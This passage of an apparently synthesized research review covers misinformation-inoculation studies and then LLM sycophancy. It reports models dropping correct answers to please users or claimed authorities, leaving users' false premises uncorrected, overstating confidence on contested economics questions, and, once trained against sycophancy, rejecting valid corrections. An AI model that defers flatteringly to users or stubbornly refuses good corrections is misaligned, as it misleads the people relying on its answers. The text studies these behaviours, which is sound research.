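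Fact-checks widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims in the United States. No other intervention did so in either the United States or Poland. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation narrowed the gap in Poland, leaving people there worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Even a fact-check could do more harm than good if people mostly see true claims. Suppose the American fact-check that stressed who made the claim changed belief in everything people read afterwards by the amounts in the table, and suppose a point of lost belief in a truth is as bad as a point of lost belief in a falsehood is good. If a share $s$ of the claims is true, the harm equals the benefit when

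$$0.106\,s = 0.352\,(1-s), \qquad s \approx 0.77.$$

If more than 77% of the claims were true, the fact-check would do more harm than good. For ordinary news coverage in the United States, that threshold is only 53%. Hoes and colleagues make a similar qualitative argument from the fact that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation.

However, the effects may be too brief to matter. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the extra doubt had disappeared. A single post is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical, but the study can't show what happens to people who see such posts every day.

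### Two larger analyses that disagree

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that inoculation games and videos both improved discernment without making people more inclined to reject news in general.

If the threshold stayed the same, inoculation must have increased belief in reliable news, the opposite of what Graham and colleagues saw in their students. Because $z(H) = d'/2 - c$, discernment can improve at a fixed threshold only if people accept more true items as well as fewer false ones. Alternatively, the threshold may have risen by too little for the analysis to detect.

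Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers on the new analysis, helped create *Bad News*, so he has a stake in the result. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, praises the analysis for its open data, open code and preregistration (publishing the research plan in advance). These practices let critics check the calculations and make it harder for a researcher's stake to influence the result unnoticed.

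The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports nearly the opposite. It pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people and finds that both inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter without improving their discernment. But only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis had received inoculation, and 2,711 in an extended analysis, so Simchon and colleagues have much stronger evidence about inoculation. The preprint is more informative about media literacy, since 5,015 people in its main analysis had received that training.

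### Why the results differ

The studies used different true items, and some true news is misleading. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real, but there was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had caused it. Someone who has learned to notice manipulation should trust this headline less, but their doubt will count as an error on a test that classes the headline as true.

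The wording of the question also matters. Graham and colleagues mostly asked whether tweets were true, whereas the *Go Viral!* researchers asked how manipulative they were. A headline can be true but misleading, and suspicious readers would be right to call it manipulative but wrong to call it false. That distinction can't justify all the doubt researchers have found, because people should not become less willing to believe a plain report of a fact.

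Critics and defenders of inoculation also disagree about the ratio of true to false items. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 Americans. People who saw more false headlines came to trust the news less. Altay and colleagues also wrote in the title of a 2023 preprint of the study that this "fuels skepticism in news judgment", but replaced that phrase with one about overconfidence when they published it.

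Van der Linden's group therefore suggests that general scepticism may come from tests with too many false items. People who notice that most items are false have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. This probably explains why the students in Victoria, who saw three false tweets for every true one, were already doubtful before they played anything.

The ratio of false to true tweets can't by itself explain why *Bad News* made players more doubtful than Tetris did, because both groups rated the same mix. It might still have made the game's effect larger. A player who has just learned six tricks and then sees them in many tweets may decide that nearly everything is fake. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people both to a game and to a ratio. The ratio is an even weaker explanation for the results of Hoes and colleagues, who used more true claims than false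 ones.

The word "inoculation" also covers lessons so different that their average effect would reveal little about any one of them. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that three 50-second videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from others, while 20-second versions mostly did not. Short written messages can be even weaker. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) gave 6,816 people either no inoculation or one of six brief texts, then showed most of them 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. One text said that 97% to 99% of expert climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The texts gave almost no protection against the disinformation.

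The choice of statistics can also change the answer. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each experiment separately, so a small improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance in most of them. Pooling dozens of experiments makes a small but consistent improvement much easier to detect. This could explain why the two analyses differ on discernment, but not why they differ on the threshold, which rose substantially in most of the groups Modirrousta-Galian and Higham studied. Simchon and colleagues included many more experiments, and videos as well as games, so some of the difference may come from the interventions rather than the statistics.

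Converting ratings into yes-or-no answers and dropping those at the midpoint of the scale, as the preprint with 30 experiments did, can also hide doubt. Suppose someone rates ten true headlines 5 out of 7 before a lesson. Afterwards they rate seven of them 5 and the other three 4, the midpoint, which means "unsure". If a researcher drops the 4s, this person appears to accept every true headline both before and after. A method that uses every point on the scale, such as the ROC curve, would show the change.

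### Which interventions make people doubt true claims?

The preregistration *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024) describes an analysis that may settle more of this. The plan is to reanalyze individual answers from many experiments and estimate changes in discernment and threshold separately. In a June 2025 update, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay had data from 13 experiments and wrote that the effectiveness of such interventions was "not (yet) clear". They do not seem to have published final results. None of the 13 experiments tested an inoculation game, so the interim data could not have resolved the main dispute.

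The evidence now favors the view that inoculation games and longer videos slightly improve discernment. Simchon and colleagues had far more data than earlier critics, and most of the critics' own figures are also in the direction of improvement. It is less certain that inoculation has no side effects. *Bad News* clearly made students in Victoria doubt true tweets, and an average across 33 experiments doesn't rule out harm from a particular game or with particular kinds of news.

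The evidence for overcorrection is stronger for messages that warn people about misinformation without helping them identify it. News coverage of misinformation reduced belief in true claims in the United States and Poland. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite an experiment by Katherine Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines.

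Fact-checks reduce belief in falsehoods more than they reduce belief in truths, so they are a better choice than general warnings. The evidence on media-literacy training is mixed. The preprint finds that such training only makes people stricter, but van der Linden and colleagues describe training that helped people in the United States, and highly educated people in India, distinguish mainstream news from false news. The lessons vary so much in content and length that both findings could be right.

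Paying people for correct answers worked better in the preprint. Among the 1,246 people who were paid, discernment improved and the threshold did not change. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a similar result, which came mainly from people accepting true stories that went against their politics. People can judge true news more accurately when they have a reason to try, so some of their doubt about it is not due to a lack of skill.

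Lessons can include feedback on the headlines readers misjudge, whereas nobody can pay readers for every headline they judge correctly. Van der Linden and colleagues report that such feedback can counteract unwanted scepticism. If people practise on both true and false items, they learn when they have doubted a truth as well as when they have believed a falsehood.

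## Do models that resist users' errors also resist good corrections?

Lessons about fake news can make people doubt true news. Similarly, a model trained to resist users' mistakes may also resist their correct objections.

A model is sycophantic if it gives a user's opinion more weight than the evidence warrants, for instance by dropping a correct answer because the user wrote "I believe the answer is C". Warranted updating means changing an answer because good evidence or a reliable source supports the change. In both cases someone makes a claim and the model changes its answer, so a developer who rewards a model for keeping its answer when challenged could reduce warranted updating along with sycophancy.

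### Users, professors and lookup tools

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, studied how much it matters that a false claim comes from the user. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, which has hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They took the questions that a model answered correctly and asked them again with an extra sentence endorsing a wrong answer. To make the wrong answer tempting, they used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick the most plausible one.

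The extra sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. Models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and the user more often than the friend. When the sentence gave the source's accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%), models followed the source more often the higher its stated accuracy. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's.

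A common explanation of sycophancy is that models have learned to seek users' approval. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader, who would check the facts, would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, and a separate task confirmed that the models understood who would see what. So the models were not simply tailoring their answers to the reader. Training on human approval could still have caused the habit, since a model that has learned to defer to users may do so even when the user won't see its answer.

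### When should a model switch?

Bayes' rule gives a rough standard. Suppose a model has confidence $q$ in its answer, A, and a source that is right with probability $r$ names a different answer, B. Suppose also that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's, and that both spread their remaining probability evenly over the other $k-1$ options. B is then more likely than A if

$$\frac{1-q}{k-1} \times r \;>\; q \times \frac{1-r}{k-1},$$

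which simplifies to $r > q$. The model should switch if the source is more reliable than the model is confident. A source with 90% accuracy should overturn an answer the model holds with 80% confidence, but not one it holds with 95%. Real mistakes are less tidy than this, but the rule shows why a model that knows a subject well should be harder to move, and why a textbook should move it more than a user who offers no reasons.

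### Is Claude Opus 5 discerning or stubborn?

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and had the user or the source suggest the right answer, which made half of all the suggestions right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time.

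On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus would look much better than Sonnet, but it was also far less likely to accept corrections from professors, textbooks and tools. We can measure how well each model separated these credible sources from users by applying the formula for discernment, with $F$ as the rate of accepting users' corrections and $H$ as the rate for credible sources. This gives about 0.2 for Opus and 1.3 for Sonnet, although Sonnet's figure is imprecise because 98% is so close to the maximum. By this measure, Opus had a much stricter threshold and made less use of the difference between a professor and a user.

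This doesn't show that Opus was worse at reaching the right answer. If nearly all the suggestions it adopted from the source were right, it accepted about half of the good corrections and almost none of the bad ones, which would be a respectable result. Opus may also have been more confident in its answers, in which case it should have switched less often under the rule above. We would need separate adoption rates for right and wrong suggestions, and Opus's confidence in each first answer, to know.

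Better evidence for a trade-off comes from changing only a model's system prompt. Shapira and colleagues tried two prompts against sycophancy. In one, they asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. In the other, they told it more bluntly not to change an answer merely because the user pushed back. Both prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. Among the four Claude and GPT models, the drops in following users and in following sources had a correlation of 0.87.

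A correlation of 0.87 means that larger drops in agreement with users usually came with larger drops in agreement with reliable sources, not that the two drops were the same size. If three prompts reduced agreement with users by 10, 20 and 40 points and agreement with reliable sources by 2, 4 and 8 points, the correlation would be a perfect 1, and any of the three might still be worth using. The figure also comes from only four models and two prompts. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume an instruction about users will change only the model's agreement with users.

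The prompts also made smaller models less accurate on ordinary trivia questions that included no user opinion. The gentler prompt reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users from 57% to 22% on questions with the usual wording, but it reduced the model's trivia accuracy from 62% to 37%.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Two behaviors can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues therefore searched two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for the weights that support sycophancy. Each model has billions of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

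For each model they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user's unsupported claim. They then estimated how much each weight $w$ contributed, using the score

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w},$$

averaged over the 512 cases. Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on the sycophantic answer, which is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if $w$ were zero, so a high score marks a weight whose removal should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

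This reduced the rate at which Llama gave in to users on new questions from 57% to 38%, while zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random had no effect. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and programming changed little. Although none of the 512 cases mentioned an expert, a book or a tool, the models also became less likely to follow these sources, even when the sources were right.

The size of this side effect differed between the models. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it named (the logarithm of the odds in that answer's favor). The table shows how much of that increase the pruning removed.

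| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User's wrong claim, when the model was right | 35% | 42% |
| Reliable source's right claim, when the model was wrong | 53% | 25% |

The pruning reduced the effect of good corrections more than that of bad ones in Llama, but did the opposite in Qwen. So reducing sycophancy does not make models less responsive to good corrections by a fixed amount.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the search using only cases where a model had followed a reliable source. The new set of 1,000 weights overlapped with the sycophancy set by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts overlapped by about 1%. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen.

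The pruning is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that some of the same weights help cause both behaviors in these two models. This overlap is plausible, since the model has to identify a claim and compare it with its own answer whether the claim comes from a user or a textbook. But the two behaviors may still be separable, because a model could learn to weigh the two sources differently after that comparison. Most of the selected weights were not shared, and nobody has run this test on the largest commercial models, whose weights are secret.

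### When the model is wrong and the user is right

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested overcorrection directly in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. In 1,000 cases where a model had answered a question wrongly, a simulated user suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure". The researchers counted how often the model accepted it.

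They compared four methods. The first was a prompt to think step by step, without training. The second was fine-tuning on invented examples meant to teach the model to disagree with users' false claims. The third was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded only correct final answers. The fourth was their own method, SMART, which searches through many chains of reasoning and then rewards the model for each step that makes the correct answer more certain. The last column gives Qwen's accuracy on a separate test where the users' questions contained false claims.

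| Method | Llama 2 accepts a good correction | Mistral accepts | Qwen2.5 accepts | Qwen2.5 is right despite a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 75% | 61% | 73% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35% | 27% | 47% | 22% |
| GRPO | 48% | 36% | 50% | 37% |
| SMART | 72% | 65% | 80% | 50% |

After fine-tuning against sycophancy, the models rejected most of the good corrections. Of the three methods that involved training, this one also protected least against users' errors. The models had learned to distrust users, which helped only a little when users were wrong and probably hurt when users were right. We can't be certain it hurt because Beigi and colleagues left untreated models out of their comparison of acceptance rates, so we can't tell from the table how far each method moved a model from its starting point.

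A high acceptance rate isn't good by itself, because a model can reach one by agreeing with nearly everything. Qwen did this with the step-by-step prompt. It accepted 73% of good corrections but was right on only 8% of the questions with a false claim, slightly below the 12% it got right with no help. How many of these corrections a model should accept is also debatable, since a hesitant user who gives no reasons is a weak source. Still, the models were wrong in all 1,000 cases, and a well-calibrated model would have been unsure of many of those answers and open to correction.

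SMART did better than both fine-tuning and GRPO on every figure in the table. This is good evidence that models can improve at both resisting users' errors and accepting their good corrections, at least models with about 7 billion parameters, which were already modest by the standards of 2025.

### Deference to titles

A user can also lend authority to an answer by attributing it to an expert. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line attributing an answer, such as B, to a particular person. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

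Endorsements from higher-ranking sources generally had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time without help. A physician's correct endorsement raised this by 38 percentage points, and a physician's wrong endorsement lowered it by 36. Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, and note that the model also became more confident after a physician misled it.

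"Bias" may be too harsh a word for much of this. If physicians are right with probability $p$, their endorsements help the model on balance when

$$0.381\,p > 0.356\,(1-p), \qquad p > 0.48.$$

A physician who is right more than about half the time on medical questions would therefore make this model more accurate. Those odds would also favor deference for Goldman's novice, who has to rely on experts. The experiment makes deference look worse than it is because it includes as many wrong endorsements as right ones. A better objection to deference is that anyone can type "a physician thinks", so a model should trust a claimed title less than a verified one.

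The opposite failure also occurred. When a first-year medical student endorsed the correct answer, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. The endorsement of a student who does better than guessing is weak evidence for an answer. The model seems to have treated the student's low rank as a reason to reject the answer, much as a contrarian rejects a claim because it is popular.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared the influence of human experts and other language models on a model's answers. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of up to nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. The group was wrong half the time. The table shows how often the models were wrong with no group, and how often they followed a group of nine that was wrong.

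| Questions | Wrong with no group | Followed nine wrong language models | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a supplied passage (BoolQ) | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Needing several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

The first column is a range across the four models, and the others are averages. Nine wrong language models added fairly few errors to those the models would have made anyway, and nine friends added about as many. Nine experts added many more. It is reasonable to give unanimous experts more weight than language models, which tend to share mistakes. Following the experts is hardest to defend on BoolQ, where the prompt included the passage containing the answer, so the model could have checked.

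Bajaj and Tiganj also set one expert against one language model. The tested models changed their original answer on only 7% to 13% of questions, but 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were toward the language model instead.

### Giving way when unsure

A person who is certain of an answer and drops it under pressure is behaving differently from one who was guessing in the first place. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two in seven models. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question up to 100 times and recorded the share $p(a)$ of its replies that chose each answer $a$. They then measured its uncertainty by the entropy of those shares,

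$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers and is unrelated to the share of true claims accepted. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time, about 0.47 if it splits 90 to 10 between two answers, and 1 if it splits evenly between them. After the model picked one of four options, the researchers offered it a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked it to choose between that and its first choice. They call a switch "pure sycophancy" if the entropy was zero.

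Models usually switched more often when they had been uncertain. On economics questions, they switched 10% of the time on average when certain and 38% when uncertain. The difference was greatest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 7% and 77%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 6% and 22%.

But uncertainty explains less of the problem than the paper's title suggests. On questions about medical diagnosis, models switched answers 31% of the time overall and 29% of the time when they had seemed certain. Most switches happened on questions where the model had shown no doubt.

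Some of that may not be sycophancy either. The model was certain only about which of four options was best, and the suggestion was not among them. A doctor who is sure that pneumonia is the most likely of four diagnoses may reasonably change their mind on hearing a fifth. This would help explain why, even at zero entropy, models switched more readily when the new option was the wrong answer they had found most plausible.

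Because every suggestion was wrong, the test doesn't show whether a model that keeps its answer is recognizing bad suggestions or would resist good ones too. Olmo 3.1 32B, which switched its answer on only 5% of business questions whether it had been certain or not, could be doing either. Guo and colleagues sensibly recommend that a tool for physicians should be easier to correct than one for patients, but a developer would need to test good suggestions as well to know which kind of tool they had built.

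### False claims that models let pass

Users often build a false claim into a request without asking whether it is true, and the model can either point it out or carry on. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 such requests with the help of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the user asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car came out in 2012. When given each request on its own, eight models corrected the false claim between 80% and 99% of the time.

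The researchers then added ordinary instructions to the same requests. The user might say that they were writing a thesis, and ask for 50 words in a certain format with no extra explanation. Of the false claims it had corrected before, GPT-5.1 now presented 90% as fact at least once, the highest share of any model tested. The share was 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the lowest was 19%, for Qwen3.5-Plus.

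"At least once" matters a great deal here, because each model had up to ten chances to fail on each claim. In a related experiment with a single try, GPT-5.1 presented 30% of the false claims as fact and Claude Sonnet 4.5 presented 4%. If every try carried the same independent risk, ten tries would produce at least one failure for

$$1 - 0.70^{10} \approx 97\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\%$$

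of the claims, which is close to the headline figures. A user who asks once should expect the lower rates. These still reached 60% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The user's background story raised the failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for a word limit and 10 for a request to stick to the task. In another test, GPT-5.1 presented 10% of the claims as fact when it had only a word limit, and 90% when the user also told it to state everything as fact without caveats. When the user also told it to ignore its safety guidelines, the rate fell to 38%, perhaps because that wording triggered the model's training to refuse.

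Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize the false claims but don't correct them. The best evidence is that the same models corrected the same claims when nothing else was in the prompt. The models were following instructions about length and format, not responding to a user who held a strong opinion, so training them to keep correct answers when users disagree might not help.

Models that work with images also often fail to correct users' mistakes. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in ten-question conversations, one for each of 1,080 photographs. The first three questions described something in the picture correctly, and the other seven described it wrongly, such as by calling a train a bus. Models corrected the user about 56% of the time when the object was wrong, 41% when a feature such as its color was wrong, and 15% when its position was.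 They objected to correct descriptions only about 1% of the time.

Ma and colleagues do not count every missing correction as an error. If someone asks whether "the bus on the tracks" is at a station, a plain "yes" may be the most helpful reply. The 1% figure is also favorable because the true descriptions always came first. After correcting its user several times, a model might become more likely to dispute true descriptions, which this test would not detect.

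### Which error is more common?

For false claims that users make in passing, models mostly correct too little. The failure is worst when the user asks for a short answer or no commentary, and when the mistake seems beside the point. Wrongly objecting to a plain true statement is rare. It could still add up, because most of what users say is true. Suppose that a share $s$ of the descriptions in a conversation about photographs are correct and the rest name the wrong object. At the rates that Ma and colleagues found, the two errors would be equally frequent when

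$$0.01\,s = 0.44\,(1-s), \qquad s \approx 0.98.$$

If users were right more than 98% of the time, the model would correct true statements more often than it would fail to correct false ones, even though it was very good at leaving true statements alone.

When a user or an expert disputes a model's answer, accepting bad corrections and rejecting good ones can both be common errors, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted most suggestions, while Claude Opus 5 rejected most of them. The clearest overcorrection occurred in models trained or instructed to resist users. For example, Mistral accepted only 27% of good corrections after fine-tuning. Developers can cause this problem while trying to stop a model from accepting bad corrections, especially if they measure only how often it keeps its original answer.

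None of these experiments sorted the claims by how widely people believe them, so a model that rejects a user's correction may be keeping to a consensus that the user has got wrong rather than being contrarian. Users who doubt settled science are a harder test of whether a model keeps to the consensus.

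## Do models tell settled questions from contested ones?

A model should keep its answer when a user denies that smoking causes lung cancer, but more readily revise its answer when a user disputes how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. This requires it to distinguish questions on which experts agree from those on which they disagree. Economics is a good subject for testing this because a panel of leading economists has voted on hundreds of propositions since 2011, and the public results show how divided they were on each.

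### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared 15 models with this panel, run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. They collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions on subjects such as trade, taxes and banking. The economists chose one of five answers, from "Strongly agree" to "Strongly disagree", or gave no opinion, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

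Gürdal and Torul told each model that it was an expert academic economist. They asked for one of the five answers, a sentence or two of reasoning and a confidence rating, and did not let the model decline to answer. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

A model's answer counted as a match if it was the panel's most common answer to that proposition. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched most often, at 64.6%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 least often, at 45.2%. The economists' own votes matched their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, a lower rate than 13 of the 15 models achieved.

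The table shows how often the economists and three of the models chose each answer.

| Answer | Economists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 49.5% | 64.2% | 48.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 32.9% | 19.9% | 0.7% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 15.9% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
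| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – | – |

The economists' percentages look lower partly because some economists gave no opinion. Excluding those responses raises their share of "Disagree" from 11.6% to 14.1% and of "Uncertain" from 21.0% to 25.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are then close to the economists on "Disagree", while Grok 4.1 chose it three times as often.

Across all 15 models, only 0.1% of answers were "Strongly agree". When the expert panel's most common answer was "Strongly agree" and a model said "Agree", Gürdal and Torul counted the answer as a mismatch. Their match rates therefore understate how often the models sided with the experts.

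### Agreement falls where the economists are divided

Gürdal and Torul also measured how many steps each model's answer was from the panel's most common answer on the five-point scale. The models made larger errors on more recent propositions, but this trend almost disappeared once they controlled for how widely the economists' votes were spread and how many chose "Uncertain". The models apparently did worse on recent propositions because the economists agreed less about them.

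Division among economists had a clear but modest effect on the models' errors. When the share of economists choosing "Uncertain" was ten percentage points higher, the models' average error was about 0.08 steps larger. Together with the year, the two measures of division explained only about 9% of the variation in the models' errors.

Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions, but anyone's score would drop somewhat on these. Suppose 90% of a panel of economists agree with one proposition, while another splits them 40%, 35% and 25% between three answers. A new economist with typical views would match the most common answer 90% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, without being any worse at economics. The most common answer also isn't necessarily true, and is an especially poor substitute for the truth when most of the panel chose something else.

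A better test is whether a model answers differently as experts become more divided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 chose "Uncertain" more often on the propositions that split the economists most. Grok 4.1 and the older Claude 3 Haiku almost never chose it, however divided the panel was. So some models can at least roughly tell contested questions from settled ones, while others either can't or don't show it in their answers.

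Every model also matched the panel less often on the 134 propositions about what someone should do than on the rest, by 3 to 16 percentage points. These depend on values as well as facts, so economists could agree about all the evidence and still vote differently.

Asking several models doesn't reveal how contested a question is. On the one-third of propositions where the economists disagreed most, two economists gave the same answer 31% of the time, but two models did so 61% of the time. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Someone who put a contested question to five chatbots might get the same answer from most of them and wrongly conclude that economists had settled it.

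### What Grok 4.1 does with open questions

Grok 4.1 matched the panel's most common answer 45.2% of the time, down from 59.0% for its predecessor, Grok 4. The table shows that Grok 4.1 agreed with 48.6% of the propositions, almost the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude called most of the others uncertain, whereas Grok rejected nearly all of them. Grok 4.1's lower score seems to reflect a tendency to judge propositions false when they were only unproven, rather than a broader rejection of expert opinion.

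The correlation between a model's answers and the economists' average answers supports this reading, since it fell only from 0.68 for Grok 4 to 0.66 for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 apparently ranked the propositions much as Grok 4 had, so its threshold probably changed more than its ability to tell them apart.

This doesn't mean Grok 4.1 is contrarian. Gürdal and Torul call models "more contrarian" than economists in fields where the models disagreed with more propositions. But economists reject some propositions too, so a model that disagrees with a proposition may be agreeing with the economists. The study also doesn't record how much of the public believed each proposition, so it can't show whether Grok 4.1 was especially likely to reject popular ones.

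Nobody outside xAI seems to know why Grok changed. Gürdal and Torul think xAI probably altered its post-training for this release, but that is a guess. xAI's instructions for its public chatbot are a less likely cause, because the researchers accessed the model through the developer API and used their own prompt. They tried only one prompt, so a different wording might have produced a smaller gap.

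### Confidence on contested questions

The models reported an average confidence of 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6.49 and Grok 4.1 averaged 8.41. If we read these ratings as percentages, every model's confidence exceeded its match rate, by 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 39 for Grok 4.1. Post-training may be part of the reason for this overconfidence.

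These gaps measure overconfidence only imperfectly, because Gürdal and Torul did not ask anyone how likely they were to match the panel. An economist who confidently disagrees with colleagues may be right. The most confident economists matched the majority less often than the moderately confident ones, apparently because many of the most confident held minority views.

Gürdal and Torul sorted answers by stated confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and match rate. Thirteen of the 15 models had a smaller gap than the economists, whose gap was 0.218, and GPT-5.2 had the smallest at 0.061. This comparison is hard to interpret because the economists were giving their own opinions rather than trying to predict the panel's, so a large gap does not mean they were poor judges of economics.

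A more informative test is whether a model becomes less confident when experts are divided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most responsive of the leading models. When the standard deviation of the economists' votes was half a step larger, its confidence was about 1.25 points lower out of 10, compared with only about 0.35 points for Grok 4.1.

On the most divisive third of the propositions, confidence also helped to predict which answers would match for some models. With each extra point of confidence, the match rate rose by about 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 16 or 17 percentage points for Grok 4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the match rate hardly changed with confidence.

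The models almost never answered "Strongly agree", even to propositions that many economists strongly supported, yet they gave high confidence ratings where economists were split. A user who saw only the answer or only the confidence rating could misjudge how settled a question was.

### When users doubt settled science

A model that recognizes a scientific consensus might still defer to a user who doubts it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some questions were about established facts, and in others the user asserted a myth. Cheon asked each question four ways: neutrally, with concern, with mild doubt and with strong doubt.

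To measure the replies, Cheon mainly counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged, or presented the consensus and its rejection as equally credible. None of the models retreated from the consensus on climate change in a single reply, but they responded to strong doubt in three ways:

- Llama asserted the consensus more strongly. Its score for such phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185.
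- Qwen's score rose by less than half as much, and its tone became softer. Cheon calls this "surface hedging", although Qwen was still asserting the consensus slightly more than before.
- Mistral's replies hardly changed.

A user who merely sounded concerned had almost no effect on Llama, so it was reacting to doubt specifically. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's replies and found the reply to the doubter more assertive in 63.6% of them, where chance would give 50%. The change was mostly in emphasis, since at every level of doubt the replies had scored near the top of a simpler 0 to 3 scale for fidelity to the consensus.

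When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama's score for rebutting climate myths rose by 0.133, but its score for rebutting vaccine myths fell by 0.050. The fall is worrying because a sceptical user may be deciding whether to have a child vaccinated. But it was small, and a reply with fewer phrases about the consensus can still reject the myth. Qwen responded to doubt about vaccines much as it did to doubt about the climate.

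Longer conversations also changed the results. Over five turns of increasing doubt about climate change, Llama's statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points on average, while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. Qwen weakened overall and Mistral became more assertive. Cheon used a modest number of questions for this part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Cheon argues that Mistral was steady in single replies only because it did not detect the user's doubt. A simple classifier using the internal activity of Llama and Qwen could distinguish neutral users from strongly sceptical ones with perfect accuracy, but accuracy was only 72% for Mistral. That is still better than chance, and Mistral did react after several turns, so it must have detected something. Cheon's broader warning is still sound, because a model that keeps its answer may not have taken the objection into account at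 all.

### Can a firmer reply to a doubter be calibrated?

Doubt from someone who gives no reasons is, at most, weak evidence that a scientific consensus is wrong. Suppose that 20% of users would doubt a consensus if it were true and 25% would doubt it if it were false. A model that starts out 99% sure has odds of 99 to 1. After hearing the doubt, its odds should be

$$\frac{99}{1} \times \frac{0.20}{0.25} \approx \frac{79}{1},$$

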